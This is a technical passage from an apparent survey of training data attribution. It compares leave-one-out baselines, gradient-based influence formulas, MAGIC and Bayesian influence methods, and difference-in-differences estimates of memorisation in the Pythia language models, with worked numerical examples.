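| Example left out | $\theta$ after the step | Full-dataset subtraction | Mean subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y=1$ | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $y=2$ | 2.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $y=3$ | 2.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| $y=6$ | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Both subtractions give the same ranking and the same gaps between scores, but they put zero in different places. Mean subtraction gives a score of 0.1 to $y=2$, which doesn't affect this step, and 0 to $y=3$, which does.

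The two baselines agree when $\bar e$ is zero. For a short run, each example's effect is approximately the step size times its gradient product score. Averaging this over the whole training set gives

$$\bar e\approx\frac{\eta}{n}\,\nabla_\theta g(\theta^f)^\top G,$$

where $G$ is again the total gradient. This is the effect of further training alone, divided by $n$ and with its sign reversed. In the table, further training alone raises $\theta$ by 0.4, so the average effect is −0.1.

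At convergence, $G$ is zero and the average effect is zero to a first approximation. For example, when the four-number model starts from $\theta=3$, the leave-one-out runs end at 3.0 on average, exactly where the full-dataset run ends.

The average effect is also zero, to a first approximation, if the further training continues until it converges, because the examples' gradients sum to zero where it ends. In the four-number regression, the effects then sum to zero even when the model starts from $\theta=2$.

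In a large dataset, the average effect of removing an example can be negligible well before convergence. In the earlier case of 50,000 examples, where further training alone has about 50 times the effect of removing one example, the average effect is about a thousandth the size of a typical one. Subtracting the mean of all 50,000 leave-one-out runs would therefore remove the drift and leave the effect of each removal almost unchanged.

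Nobody does all 50,000 runs, so the average has to come from a sample. With a random sample of 100 examples, it differs from the average over the whole dataset by about 10% of the standard deviation of the effects, and with 50 examples by about 14%. This is usually acceptable. If the examples were instead chosen for their large predicted influence, as in Koh and Liang and in Basu et al., their average effect could be far from zero.

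### What the mean hides

Mean subtraction makes the sign of a score depend on the other examples tested. For the squared-error loss on the test example $y=4$, the scores from full-dataset subtraction average 0.1825. The helpful example $y=3$ has a score of 0.165, so subtracting the mean changes its score to about −0.02 and makes it look slightly harmful.

If the examples that Wei and colleagues call "most helpful" and "most harmful" were chosen by mean-subtracted scores, the example with the lowest score might only be less helpful than the rest. The labels are probably right when the sample is random and the model is near convergence. With 100 examples, the average effect is then likely to be within about 0.2 standard deviations of zero, while the most extreme scores are usually much further away. The signs of scores near zero are less certain.

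Scores from separate samples are not comparable either. Suppose one investigator tests only $y=1$ and $y=2$ in the four-number regression, and another tests only $y=3$ and $y=6$.

| Example left out | Tested with | True effect on $\theta$ | Mean subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y=1$ | $y=2$ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| $y=2$ | $y=1$ | 0 | −0.05 |
| $y=3$ | $y=6$ | −0.1 | 0.15 |
| $y=6$ | $y=3$ | −0.4 | −0.15 |

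If they combine their results, $y=3$ has the highest score, although removing it lowers $\theta$ and removing $y=1$ raises it.

Subtracting the mean removes any effect that all the tested examples share. Suppose the 50 tested training examples all have the same label as the test example, and removing any one of them raises the test loss by 0.01. All 50 are helpful, but subtracting the mean gives each a score of zero.

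### An error in the full-dataset run

Mean subtraction has the advantage that an error in the full-dataset run cannot affect it. The next table shows what happens in the four-number regression if the full-dataset run ends 0.2 too high, at 2.6, or 0.2 too low, while all the leave-one-out runs end at the correct values.

| Example left out | Correct control, 2.4 | Control too high, 2.6 | Control too low, 2.2 | Mean subtraction in all three cases |
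|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y=1$ | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $y=2$ | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $y=3$ | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $y=6$ | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Cosine similarity with the gradient product scores | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

When the control ends too high, every score is negative, as if all four examples were raising the prediction. If the error changed sign between epochs, the cosine similarity would jump between 0.87 and 0.56 even though the leave-one-out runs had not changed. The noisy curves on Folktables and SST-2 fit this pattern.

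Errors in the leave-one-out runs affect both methods. If the run without $y=1$ ended 0.2 too high, full-dataset subtraction would add 0.2 to that example's score and leave the other scores unchanged. Mean subtraction would add 0.15 to that example's score and subtract 0.05 from each of the others. With 100 examples instead of four, the same error would add 0.198 to one score and subtract 0.002 from each of the rest.

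We can also compare the overall amount of noise. The noise that runs with the same seed share cancels under either method. Suppose that each run's output also has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After averaging over $r$ seeds, the noise variance of a score is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{r}\ \text{ for full-dataset subtraction},\qquad \Big(1-\frac1l\Big)\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\ \text{ for mean subtraction}.$$

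Mean subtraction therefore roughly halves the variance by removing the control's noise, which shifts every score for a test output by the same amount.

Averaging the cosine similarity over 100 test examples may not smooth out this noise, because a single unusual full-dataset run can disturb the scores for many test examples at once. Vary and colleagues describe the same problem in retraining experiments, where errors are correlated because one training run supplies the outputs for all the test examples.

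### What happens to the cosine similarity

Mean subtraction gave a cosine similarity of 0.88 in the last table, although the gradient product scores predict the true effects perfectly up to scale. Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the predicted scores, and let $\rho$ be their Pearson correlation with the measured scores. When the measured scores have a mean of zero, the cosine similarity is

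$$\cos=\rho\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+m^2}}.$$

The gradient product scores are $1,0,-1$ and $-4$, so $m=-1$ and $s^2=3.5$. With $\rho=1$, the formula gives $\sqrt{3.5/4.5}$, or 0.88.

This formula shows a weakness in the main comparison. Wei and colleagues chose cosine similarity partly because it is sensitive to a constant added to every score, but subtracting the mean removes that constant from the measured scores before the comparison. A prediction method whose scores have a non-zero average then gets a lower cosine similarity, even when that average is correct.

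They do not describe centring the predicted scores in the same way. Centring these too would make the cosine similarity equal to the Pearson correlation. The penalty should be small for a random sample from a nearly converged model, because $m$ is then small compared with $s$. It could be larger for a model whose training stopped early or for a sample that is not random.

A shift in the measured scores can also make a prediction look better than it is. The lists $4,2$ and $2,4$ rank the two examples in opposite orders, so their Pearson correlation is −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.8 because both have a large positive average.

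This may have happened on SST-2. In the first version of Wei and colleagues' paper, from December 2024, the vertical axis of the SST-2 plot extends to 0.8 for full-dataset subtraction but only to 0.4 for mean subtraction. These limits roughly suggest that the noisy curves had higher peaks. Higher peaks would not be evidence that full-dataset subtraction measured the examples' effects more accurately, since both methods have the same Pearson correlation with the predictions.

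### How much averaging over seeds helps

To see how many seeds were needed, Wei and colleagues divided their 100 seeds into groups of equal size, averaged the scores within each group and compared the averages with the gradient-based predictions. The similarity rose with the number of seeds per group on every dataset and with both baselines. The increase was especially large for full-dataset subtraction, which they attribute to its greater noise.

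Most of the improvement came with the first 10 or 20 seeds, as we would expect if the noise variance is proportional to $1/r$. In that case, the first 10 seeds remove 90% of the variance, and the next 90 remove only another 9%. With 20 seeds instead of 100, the BERT experiment would have taken about 200 GPU-hours instead of 1,000.

Their summary of the results may exaggerate the benefit. For each group size, they averaged the similarity over all the groups at each point in training, then reported the peak of the resulting curve. With one seed per group, this curve averages 100 groups and should be fairly smooth, but with 100 seeds per group there is only one group, so random bumps remain and the peak is likely to be high by chance. The bias would be worst for full-dataset subtraction, whose curves were the noisiest. Choosing the point in training beforehand would avoid this problem.

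Random error in the control falls slowly once $r$ is large. Reducing it by another factor of 10 would take 10,000 seeds instead of 100.

Repeating only the full-dataset run may be more efficient. Every score depends on this control, so making it more precise improves all of them. If the noise is independent between runs, the most efficient plan gives the control $\sqrt l$ times as many runs as each left-out example. For 100 examples with 100 seeds each, that is 1,000 full-dataset runs alongside 10,000 leave-one-out runs. The total number of runs rises by 9%, and the control's random error falls by a factor of about 3.

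The plan works less well if batch order causes most of the noise. Extra full-dataset runs with new orders would have no matching leave-one-out runs, so subtracting them would no longer cancel that noise.

### Why the bias may have persisted

Wei and colleagues do not explain why subtracting the full-dataset run left a bias on two datasets, even with 100 seeds, but not on the other four. The explanations below are conjecture.

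Ordinary run noise that 100 seeds did not average away could make the curves uneven. If the full-dataset run is only as noisy as each leave-one-out run, its error should usually be no larger than the spread of the measured scores. A shift equal to that spread lowers the cosine similarity by about 30% when the predicted scores average zero. Larger swings would suggest an error that all the leave-one-out runs share and the full-dataset run lacks.

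The way examples are removed could cause such an error on SST-2. At every step, a leave-one-out run has to calculate the removed example's loss as well as the batch's. BERT normally trains with dropout, so this extra calculation may use up random numbers. The leave-one-out runs could then share one sequence of dropout choices from the first step onwards, while the full-dataset run follows another. Wei and colleagues say their seeds control only the order of the examples. If every seed used the same dropout sequences, averaging over seeds would not remove the mismatch.

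One way to test this would be to have the full-dataset run calculate the loss of one extra example at each step and multiply it by zero. The training objective would stay the same, but the random numbers would match those in the leave-one-out runs. If the bias disappeared, the mismatch in random numbers would be the cause. This explanation probably doesn't apply to Folktables, because Wei and colleagues don't mention dropout in their small networks.

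The two datasets also had the least further training relative to their original training. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of epochs gives a rough measure of the amount of training. By this measure, further training was about 0.25% of the original training on Folktables and 0.5% on SST-2, compared with 2% to 5% on the other datasets. Removing an example may have had so little effect in these short, slow runs that even small numerical differences from the control, such as rounding errors, were noticeable. With only six datasets, however, the pattern could be a coincidence.

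Part of the shift may also have been a real average effect of the examples. The average effect of 50 or 100 examples need not be zero, particularly on SST-2, where it depends heavily on whether the two dominant examples cancel each other out. But a real average effect should change fairly smoothly as training continues, so it doesn't explain well why the shift jumped between measurements.

### Choosing a baseline

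Researchers testing 50 drugs face the same choice when they decide whether to compare each drug with a placebo group or with the average result for all 50. Comparing with a placebo can show whether a drug works at all, but an error in measuring the placebo group makes every drug look better or worse. Comparing with the average avoids that error but can only show which drugs work better than the others.

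The two baselines are interchangeable for ranking training examples and for correlations calculated separately for each test output, so the investigator can skip the full-dataset runs in these cases. Mean subtraction is also reasonable for cosine similarity if the examples are a random sample and the model is nearly converged, because it removes the drift and the control's noise but little of the effect under study.

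Subtracting the full-dataset run is necessary to determine whether an example helps or harms, how large its effect is, or how it compares with an example from another sample. It is also safer when the investigator selected the examples because they seemed influential. In these cases, the investigator needs enough seeds to estimate the control's error as well as the scores.

Reporting both the mean-subtracted and the full-dataset scores takes little extra work, because they differ only by $\bar v$. A study can publish the mean-subtracted scores with $\bar v$ and its standard error for each test output, and readers can add $\bar v$ back to recover the full-dataset scores. Each seed gives one estimate of $\bar v$, so the standard error can be computed from the spread over 100 seeds.

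These figures could narrow down the explanations for the results on Folktables and SST-2. If $\bar v$ were usually within about two standard errors of zero, random noise in the control would be enough to explain them, and more full-dataset runs should reduce that noise. If $\bar v$ were consistently further from zero, either the tested examples had a real average effect or the full-dataset run differed from the others in some way other than the missing example. Leaving out a new random sample of examples would help separate these two cases, because a fault in the control would shift the new scores by about the same amount.

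## How well gradient formulas predict the adjusted scores

Computing the adjusted scores by further training takes thousands of runs, while a gradient formula needs only the finished model and the data. Wei and colleagues therefore tested how closely eight existing formulas predict the adjusted scores, which they treated as the correct answers.

### One approximation behind all the formulas

Wei and colleagues derive the formulas from a single simplified version of further training. Let $G$ and $H$ be the gradient and curvature of the total training loss $R$ at the finished parameters. For a small parameter change $\Delta$, further training approximately minimises

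$$R(\theta^f)+G^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2,$$

where the last term keeps the parameters close to where they started.

Dropping the curvature term gives Grad-Dot. As before, $G$ then cancels in the difference between $\Delta_{-i}$, the solution without example $i$, and $\Delta_{\text{full}}$, the solution for the full dataset. This leaves the example's gradient divided by $\lambda$, so Grad-Dot predicts the adjusted score up to scale.

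Influence functions keep the curvature term. Each example contributes to the curvature as well as to the gradient, so reducing its weight by $\epsilon$ changes both, and the minimum moves to where

$$G-\epsilon\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^f)+\big(H-\epsilon\nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\theta^f)+\lambda I\big)\Delta=0.$$

At $\epsilon=0$ the solution is $\Delta_{\text{full}}=-(H+\lambda I)^{-1}G$. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at that point gives the generalised influence function, which is the earlier formula with the extra term, now including damping:

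$$\Delta_{-i}-\Delta_{\text{full}}\approx\epsilon\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^f)+\nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\theta^f)\,\Delta_{\text{full}}\big).$$

Here $G$ does not cancel completely, because it determines $\Delta_{\text{full}}$. The drift therefore changes what removing the example does, even after the subtraction.

With the Gauss–Newton matrix, the extra term only rescales each example's score. For squared error, it replaces the example's error at the finished model with its predicted error after the full-dataset run. In the four-number regression, this changes the error from $2-y$ to $3-y$, so without damping the standard formula gives $(2-y)/4$ and the generalised one gives $(3-y)/4$.

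Wei and colleagues left the extra term out of their experiments, as earlier methods do, but they suggest it as a starting point for better formulas. For a nearly converged model, an investigator could approximate the term by training further on the full dataset and computing each example's gradient at the resulting parameters.

### The right answer depends on the length of the run

In the four-number regression, the adjusted effect on $\theta$ is $0.1(2-y)$ after one step and $(3-y)/3$ after training to the end. The table shows the scores between these points, with a step size of 0.1.

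| Steps | $y=1$ | $y=2$ | $y=3$ | $y=6$ | Cosine similarity with Grad-Dot | Cosine similarity with the generalised formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 | −0.13 | −0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.19 | −0.09 | −0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.30 | −0.02 | −0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| To the end | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

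Grad-Dot is exact at first and gets worse, while the generalised formula improves. The control is perfect in every row, so better subtraction could not make a single formula correct throughout. The standard influence formula has the same cosine similarities as Grad-Dot here because a one-parameter model has only one curvature to divide by.

With more parameters, dividing by the curvature also matters. Suppose that removing an example pushes two parameters equally hard, but the loss has a curvature of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. With a step size of 0.1, both parameters move by 0.1 in the first step. The first parameter soon stops, while the second keeps moving. The second has moved about 10 times as far as the first after 100 steps, 63 times as far after 1,000 steps, and 100 times as far in the end. Grad-Dot corresponds to a ratio of 1 throughout, and an undamped influence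 function to a ratio of 100, so we should expect Grad-Dot to do better in short runs and influence functions in long ones.

A damped influence function falls between the two. In this example, a damping of 0.01 lowers the assumed ratio to about 50, and a damping of 1 lowers it to about 2.

### Eight formulas against further training

The experiments used the six datasets and 100 seeds described earlier, with mean subtraction for the main results.

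| Method | What it calculates | Match with the adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | Inner product of the two gradients | Among the best at first, then decays |
| Grad-Cos | The same, divided by the gradients' lengths | Usually below Grad-Dot, also decays |
| DataInf | A cheap layer-by-layer influence formula | Slightly above Grad-Dot, also decays |
| Conjugate gradient | Influence with the Gauss–Newton matrix, solved iteratively | Steady or rising, with a lower peak |
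| LiSSA | The same, with a different iterative solver | Similar on small networks, worse on larger ones |
| LiSSA with the Hessian | Influence with the true curvature | Consistently worse than LiSSA |
| EK-FAC | Influence with a structured approximation for each layer | Below LiSSA on three datasets, similar or better on three |
| TRAK, one model | Influence after randomly compressing the gradients | Poor |

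DataInf is designed to use curvature, but its scores usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with Grad-Dot's. Its formula subtracts a correction from a weighted version of Grad-Dot, and Wei and colleagues infer that the correction was small.

On Folktables, conjugate gradient improved during the run and overtook the first-order methods, which had decayed by then. But within the lengths tested, neither conjugate gradient nor LiSSA matched the first-order methods' best similarity. The pattern was broadly the same on the four tabular datasets when the researchers used Adam for further training, except that conjugate gradient and LiSSA also peaked and decayed on Concrete and Energy.

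The comparison may be slightly unfair to influence functions. Wei and colleagues used a damping of 0.01 for conjugate gradient and LiSSA, and noticed that the similarity rose with more damping. We would expect this if the runs were short for that damping. Choosing the damping for each run length might have narrowed the gap. Wei and colleagues also suggest using damping to combine the strengths of both kinds of method.

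They also suggest that the first-order scores decay faster when the model is further from convergence. They did not test this, but it would be easy to compare the speed of decay with how far the full-dataset run moves the parameters.

These results are not evidence about how much an example contributed to the original run, because the formulas' predictions hardly matched the results of retraining from scratch on Concrete and Energy.

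### Weaker results on images and text

The formulas that Wei and colleagues could run on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 did much worse there. Conjugate gradient was too slow for either dataset, and LiSSA with the Hessian ran out of memory on SST-2. The distribution of the measured scores partly explains the weaker results. On FICO and Folktables, the scores were spread fairly evenly on both sides of zero. On CIFAR-10, a few examples had large positive scores and hardly any had large negative ones, and this imbalance was stronger after 11 steps than after one. On SST-2, one or two examples stood out and largely determined the cosine similarity.

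The optimiser may also have lowered the similarity on SST-2. BERT was trained with AdamW, which scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, whereas Grad-Dot assumes plain gradient steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch. They removed an example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run, and compared the resulting change in loss with the predictions of formulas that trace the effect through the later steps. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00001, the Spearman correlation was 0.84 when the formula accounted for AdamW and 0.48 when it assumed plain steps.

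This can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 network trained with plain gradient steps and its scores were also hard to predict.

### Checking the answer key, and what it cost

A formula could also match poorly because the measured scores are bad. The mislabelling test described earlier is some evidence against this. The scores did clearly better than guessing on all three datasets, with standard errors of at most 1.2 percentage points over 40 trials.

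The Folktables result, 62.7%, is still weak, and the test has no simple baseline, such as ranking the examples by their loss, which might work as well with very little computation. Wei and colleagues do not say whether the original models had trained on the flipped labels. If BERT had seen only the correct labels, the flipped ones would have produced very large gradients, which would make the 99.5% on SST-2 less impressive.

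The study took about 3,000 GPU-hours. Further training of BERT took 1,000, further training of the CIFAR-10 network perhaps 400, and the mislabelling test on BERT another 400. Running LiSSA on the two larger models took about 500, so gradient formulas can also require a lot of compute.

Wei and colleagues suggest using fewer seeds, or using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Their reviewers pointed to studies that instead train on the test example and measure the change in each training example's loss. Grad-Dot is the same in both directions, so for a short run the reversed method should give similar scores, and it needs one run per test example instead of one per training example.

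### How long to train

Wei and colleagues leave open how long further training should run, but suggest that its agreement with the gradient formulas may provide part of the answer. This risks circularity, because an investigator who stops the run where Grad-Dot fits best has chosen a benchmark that favors Grad-Dot.

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested the shortest possible run, a single step, on Llama3-8B-Instruct. For each of 500 generated texts, it trained the model on the highest-scoring training example and measured the change in the text's likelihood. For a plain gradient step, this change is approximately the step size times Grad-Dot, so the test favours methods that resemble Grad-Dot and provides little evidence about longer runs.

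Deng and colleagues found that the errors in their formula grew with both the learning rate and the number of steps after the removal. When few steps remained, the formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates they tried. An investigator should therefore choose the number of steps and the learning rate together.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested different run lengths on language models learning arithmetic. They started each run from a saved checkpoint and computed scores with Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC method, which differentiates through every training step. To check the scores, they removed random sets of training text and repeated the run from the same checkpoint.

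| Model and run | Rank correlation between predicted and measured changes |
|---|---|
| 152 million parameters, four 100-step runs | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 86 million parameters, 400-step run | −0.08 |
| 86 million parameters, all 30,518 steps, two seeds | 0.17 and 0.22 |

The 400-step result does not isolate the effect of length, because the longer runs also used smaller batches. The full-length calculation overflowed and left 44.7% of the scores without a finite value. The researchers obtained the figures in the last row only by limiting the size of the intermediate gradients.

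Grad-Dot from a single checkpoint had a correlation near zero on the same removals where MAGIC reached 0.57 to 0.99. Grad-Dot did much better on the small tabular networks of Wei and colleagues. The language models were learning a new skill during these runs, so their gradients probably changed much faster than those of a finished model. A run length that suits one model may therefore be far too long for another.

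Lee and colleagues also compared rankings of the same pieces of text across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and found correlations of only −0.01 to 0.09. If two seeds produce scores with a correlation of 0.09, an average over 10 seeds has a correlation of about 0.7 with the average over all possible seeds, and 100 seeds raise this to about 0.95. If the correlation were zero, averaging would have no shared ranking to recover. Further training of a finished model may be more stable, but researchers should measure the agreement between seeds before choosing how many to use.

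Together these results support using short runs at a low learning rate. A sensible minimum run length is one where the differences between examples clearly exceed the noise between seeds. Reporting scores at several lengths would also show whether the ranking of examples depends on run length.

### Differentiating through further training

MAGIC could also replace the leave-one-out runs. An investigator would train the finished model further on the full dataset, then work backwards through the training steps to compute the derivative of the test output with respect to each example's weight. These derivatives are measured relative to the full-dataset run, so they contain no separate effect of further training. In the four-number regression, their cosine similarity with the adjusted scores is above 0.999 at every run length in the table. At convergence they equal $(3-y)/4$, the same as the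 generalised influence function.

When training is not smooth enough, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a similar setup, training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then cover only the data used after that point. This is a drawback for measuring contribution, but not for measuring the sensitivity of a finished model.

The compute MAGIC needs depends on the number of test outputs, not the number of training examples. For SST-2, Wei and colleagues needed 5,000 leave-one-out runs to score 50 training examples on 100 test outputs. MAGIC takes three to five times the compute of a run for each test output and seed, so it would need the equivalent of 30,000 to 50,000 runs, but it would score every training example.

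*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that reduce this computation. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can differentiate a weighted sum of many test outputs. The methods choose a small number of such sums and estimate each output's scores from the results. With the same number of passes, they outperformed the alternatives on a CIFAR-10 network and a language model with 92 million parameters.

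### Sampling around the finished model

Bayesian influence functions avoid both leave-one-out runs and backward passes through training. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) continue training with random noise added to every step and a pull back towards the finished parameters. They record the losses on the training and test examples as the parameters change. If the losses on a training example and a test example tend to rise and fall together, the training example is helpful. The covariance between the two losses estimates how much the average test loss would rise if the training example were given zero weight.

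Without the pull, the parameter in the four-number regression would have mean 3 and variance 1/4. The covariance between $\theta$ and the loss on an example is then $(3-y)/4$, which is again the generalised influence function. A strong pull keeps the parameter near 2 and makes the scores proportional to $2-y$, like Grad-Dot, so choosing the strength of the pull replaces choosing how long to train.

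Kreer and colleagues point out that their definition applies at any stage of training, but drift can distort the estimates. If the model is improving while they record the losses, many losses will fall together, which increases their covariance. Discarding the early steps, which the paper treats as optional, reduces this problem.

They tested the Bayesian method against retraining on random subsets, not against further training. It matched EK-FAC on CIFAR-10 but did worse than EK-FAC on a small fine-tuned language model. They attribute the worse result to the difficulty of sampling. EK-FAC was about five times faster on CIFAR-10, but the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster on the largest language models they timed.

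### Examples the model has already learned

None of these methods avoids the problem that a reviewer raised with Wei and colleagues, which is that a model may be saturated on an example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* gives a formula for it. If a language model assigns probability $p$ to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), then

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}},\qquad L_{\text{log-odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

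At $p=0.999$, the usual cross-entropy gradient is a thousandth of the log-odds gradient. So once the model knows a fact, the token that states it can have almost no weight in the score.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. In one test, Grad-Dot placed only 1% of the correct documents among the top results. Using log-odds gradients raised this to 35%, and also counting only the 10 highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%.

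The log-odds score helps to find where a fact came from because it recovers evidence of a saturated example's past contribution. It does not correct an error in further training. A leave-one-out run uses the ordinary loss, so a saturated example really does have little effect on a short run.

The same distinction complicates a negative result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama2-7b on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, then checked whether each method ranked a harmful example first for a harmful reply. Three gradient-based methods succeeded at most 7.3% of the time, while a method that compares the model's internal representations succeeded 97.7% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the failure partly to uncertain convergence. But their test assumes that harmful examples have the most influence, and a model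 that has learned all 20 may change little when any one of them is removed. Training the finished model further without each example in turn would show whether the formulas were wrong or the model no longer depended on that example.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers test a proposed change to the training data directly, for example with a short trial near the end of training, instead of giving more weight to whatever data had the most influence in the past. Its reason is that data that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, while other data may become useful only then.

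## Using other examples as the control in language models

Developers who saved checkpoints while training a large language model can estimate the effect of its training text without extra training runs. They compare how the model's performance changed on text it had just trained on with how it changed over the same period on text it never saw. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to estimate memorisation, defined as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict that text.

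Unseen text serves as the control in place of a full-dataset run, so the comparison is between two outputs of the same model rather than the same output on two models.

### Subtracting one change from another

Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint $c$, of texts that the model trained on at step $g$. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text, so a higher value means a better prediction. Let $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ be the same average for unseen texts. The estimated effect is

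$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big[\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big]-\big[\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| Texts | Before step $g$ | At checkpoint $c$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on at step $g$ | −5,000 | −4,930 | 70 |
| Unseen | −5,060 | −5,020 | 40 |
| Difference | 60 | 90 | 30 |

The gain of 70 is like an unadjusted score, since it includes the 40 that the model would have gained anyway. Comparing the two groups only at checkpoint $c$ gives a difference of 90, but 60 of that existed before the model trained on either group. Difference-in-differences removes both errors and gives 30.

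This answer assumes that, if the model had not trained on them, the trained texts would have improved as much as the unseen ones. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. If the trained texts would have gained 50 without that training, the true effect is 20. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens. This assumption could fail if the model had already seen a copy of the text.

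Parallel trends is a weaker assumption than requiring the training and validation texts to be alike, because a constant difference between the two groups cancels. This is useful because developers sometimes remove duplicates from their training data but not from their validation data. However, a difference in how fast the model learns the two groups does not cancel. Texts in the same shuffled dataset that the model has not yet trained on would be an even closer match than validation texts.

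Difference-in-differences is also less noisy than a comparison at one checkpoint if the correlation between texts' log-likelihoods before and after training is above 0.5. Suppose log-likelihoods vary between texts with a standard deviation of 1,000, and there are 100 trained and 2,000 unseen texts. The single-checkpoint comparison has a standard error of about 102. With a correlation of 0.99, difference-in-differences reduces it to about 14, because it compares each text with itself before training. This noise comes from the choice of texts, not from seeds, and the estimate describes one training run rather than an average over possible runs.

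### Memorisation in the Pythia models

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers published the training data and regular checkpoints. The first pass through the data took about 95,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers treated the text used between two consecutive checkpoints as one group. They sampled 100 sequences per group and 2,000 from the validation set.

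Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. At the first checkpoint after training on a group, the effect roughly followed the learning rate, so it was larger early in training. It then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps, except in the smallest model, where none of it lasted. The effect was no longer statistically significant for many groups by the end of the first pass, and the most recent groups had the largest effects. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large steps early in training overwrite what the model learned earlier. They recommend placing text early in training if developers want to use it but do not want the model to memorise it.

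With 100 sequences per group, a small effect could exist without being statistically significant. The results also depend on the measure, since most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared when the researchers used the share of correctly predicted tokens instead of the log-likelihood.

The estimates are averages over groups. An average effect of 30 could mean that each of 100 sequences gained 30, or that one gained 3,000 and the rest gained nothing. This seriously limits their use for privacy questions, which usually concern a particular text.

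They also describe only the model's performance on the texts themselves. To test whether a text changed the model's answers to questions, an investigator could write a question about each text, then compare the model's answers about trained texts with its answers about unseen ones.

Difference-in-differences also leaves out any effect of training on an example that improves predictions on unseen text equally. In the four-number regression, one step on the full dataset moves $\theta$ from 2 to 2.4, entirely because of $y=6$, and lowers the loss on that example by 1.52. The loss on an unseen example that also equals 6 falls by 1.52 too, so the estimated effect is zero. This hardly matters for one unduplicated sequence among nearly 100 million, which barely changes the model's predictions for unrelated text, but it would matter when measuring what the model learned from a whole group of texts.

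### Later studies of memorisation

A common test of memorisation is to give a model the beginning of a text and check whether it reproduces the continuation word for word. Lesci and colleagues point out that this test assumes the model could not have reproduced the continuation without training on the text. The assumption is reasonable for a long, complex passage but not for a short or predictable one.

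In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used this test to select sequences that Pythia models had memorised, and compared them with sequences the models could not reproduce. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the losses of the two groups separated within the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, even for memorised sequences that occur at most five times in the training data. They conclude that much memorisation happens very early in training.

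A sequence that occurs five times at random positions has only about a 3% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 steps. So unless the model had seen near-copies, most of the early gap must have existed before it trained on these sequences, probably because they are easier to predict. Difference-in-differences would subtract this gap.

Their results on forgetting are more informative. They simulated training steps at the saved checkpoints and measured how steps on a memorised sequence, and steps on other data, affected the loss on that sequence. Steps on other data tended to undo the memorisation of sequences that occur more than five times, but had little effect on average on rarer memorised sequences. Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation of many groups fades, and these results suggest which texts need repetition to stay memorised. The evidence comes from only 32 sequences of each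 kind.

A model can also get worse at predicting unseen text during training. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the loss on a held-out string first falls as the model learns the language, then rises as it memorises other strings. Suppose the held-out loss falls to 1.2 and then rises to 1.6, while the loss on a comparable trained string is 0.5. The gap of 1.1 correctly estimates the effect of training on the string, but 0.4 of it exists because the model got worse at unseen strings. The paper therefore proposes "contextual memorization", which compares the loss on the trained string with the lowest loss that learning the language alone would have achieved, giving 0.7 in this example. The two measures should differ less for Pythia's first pass, when the model sees most text only once.

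### One training step on a single passage

Other researchers want to know how a passage affects a different output, such as the answer to a factual question. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter language model they had trained on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. They wrote prompts for 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. For each fact, they used several methods to retrieve passages and took the 10 that each method ranked highest. They then took one training step on each passage separately, which they call a tail-patch step, always starting from the final checkpoint, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

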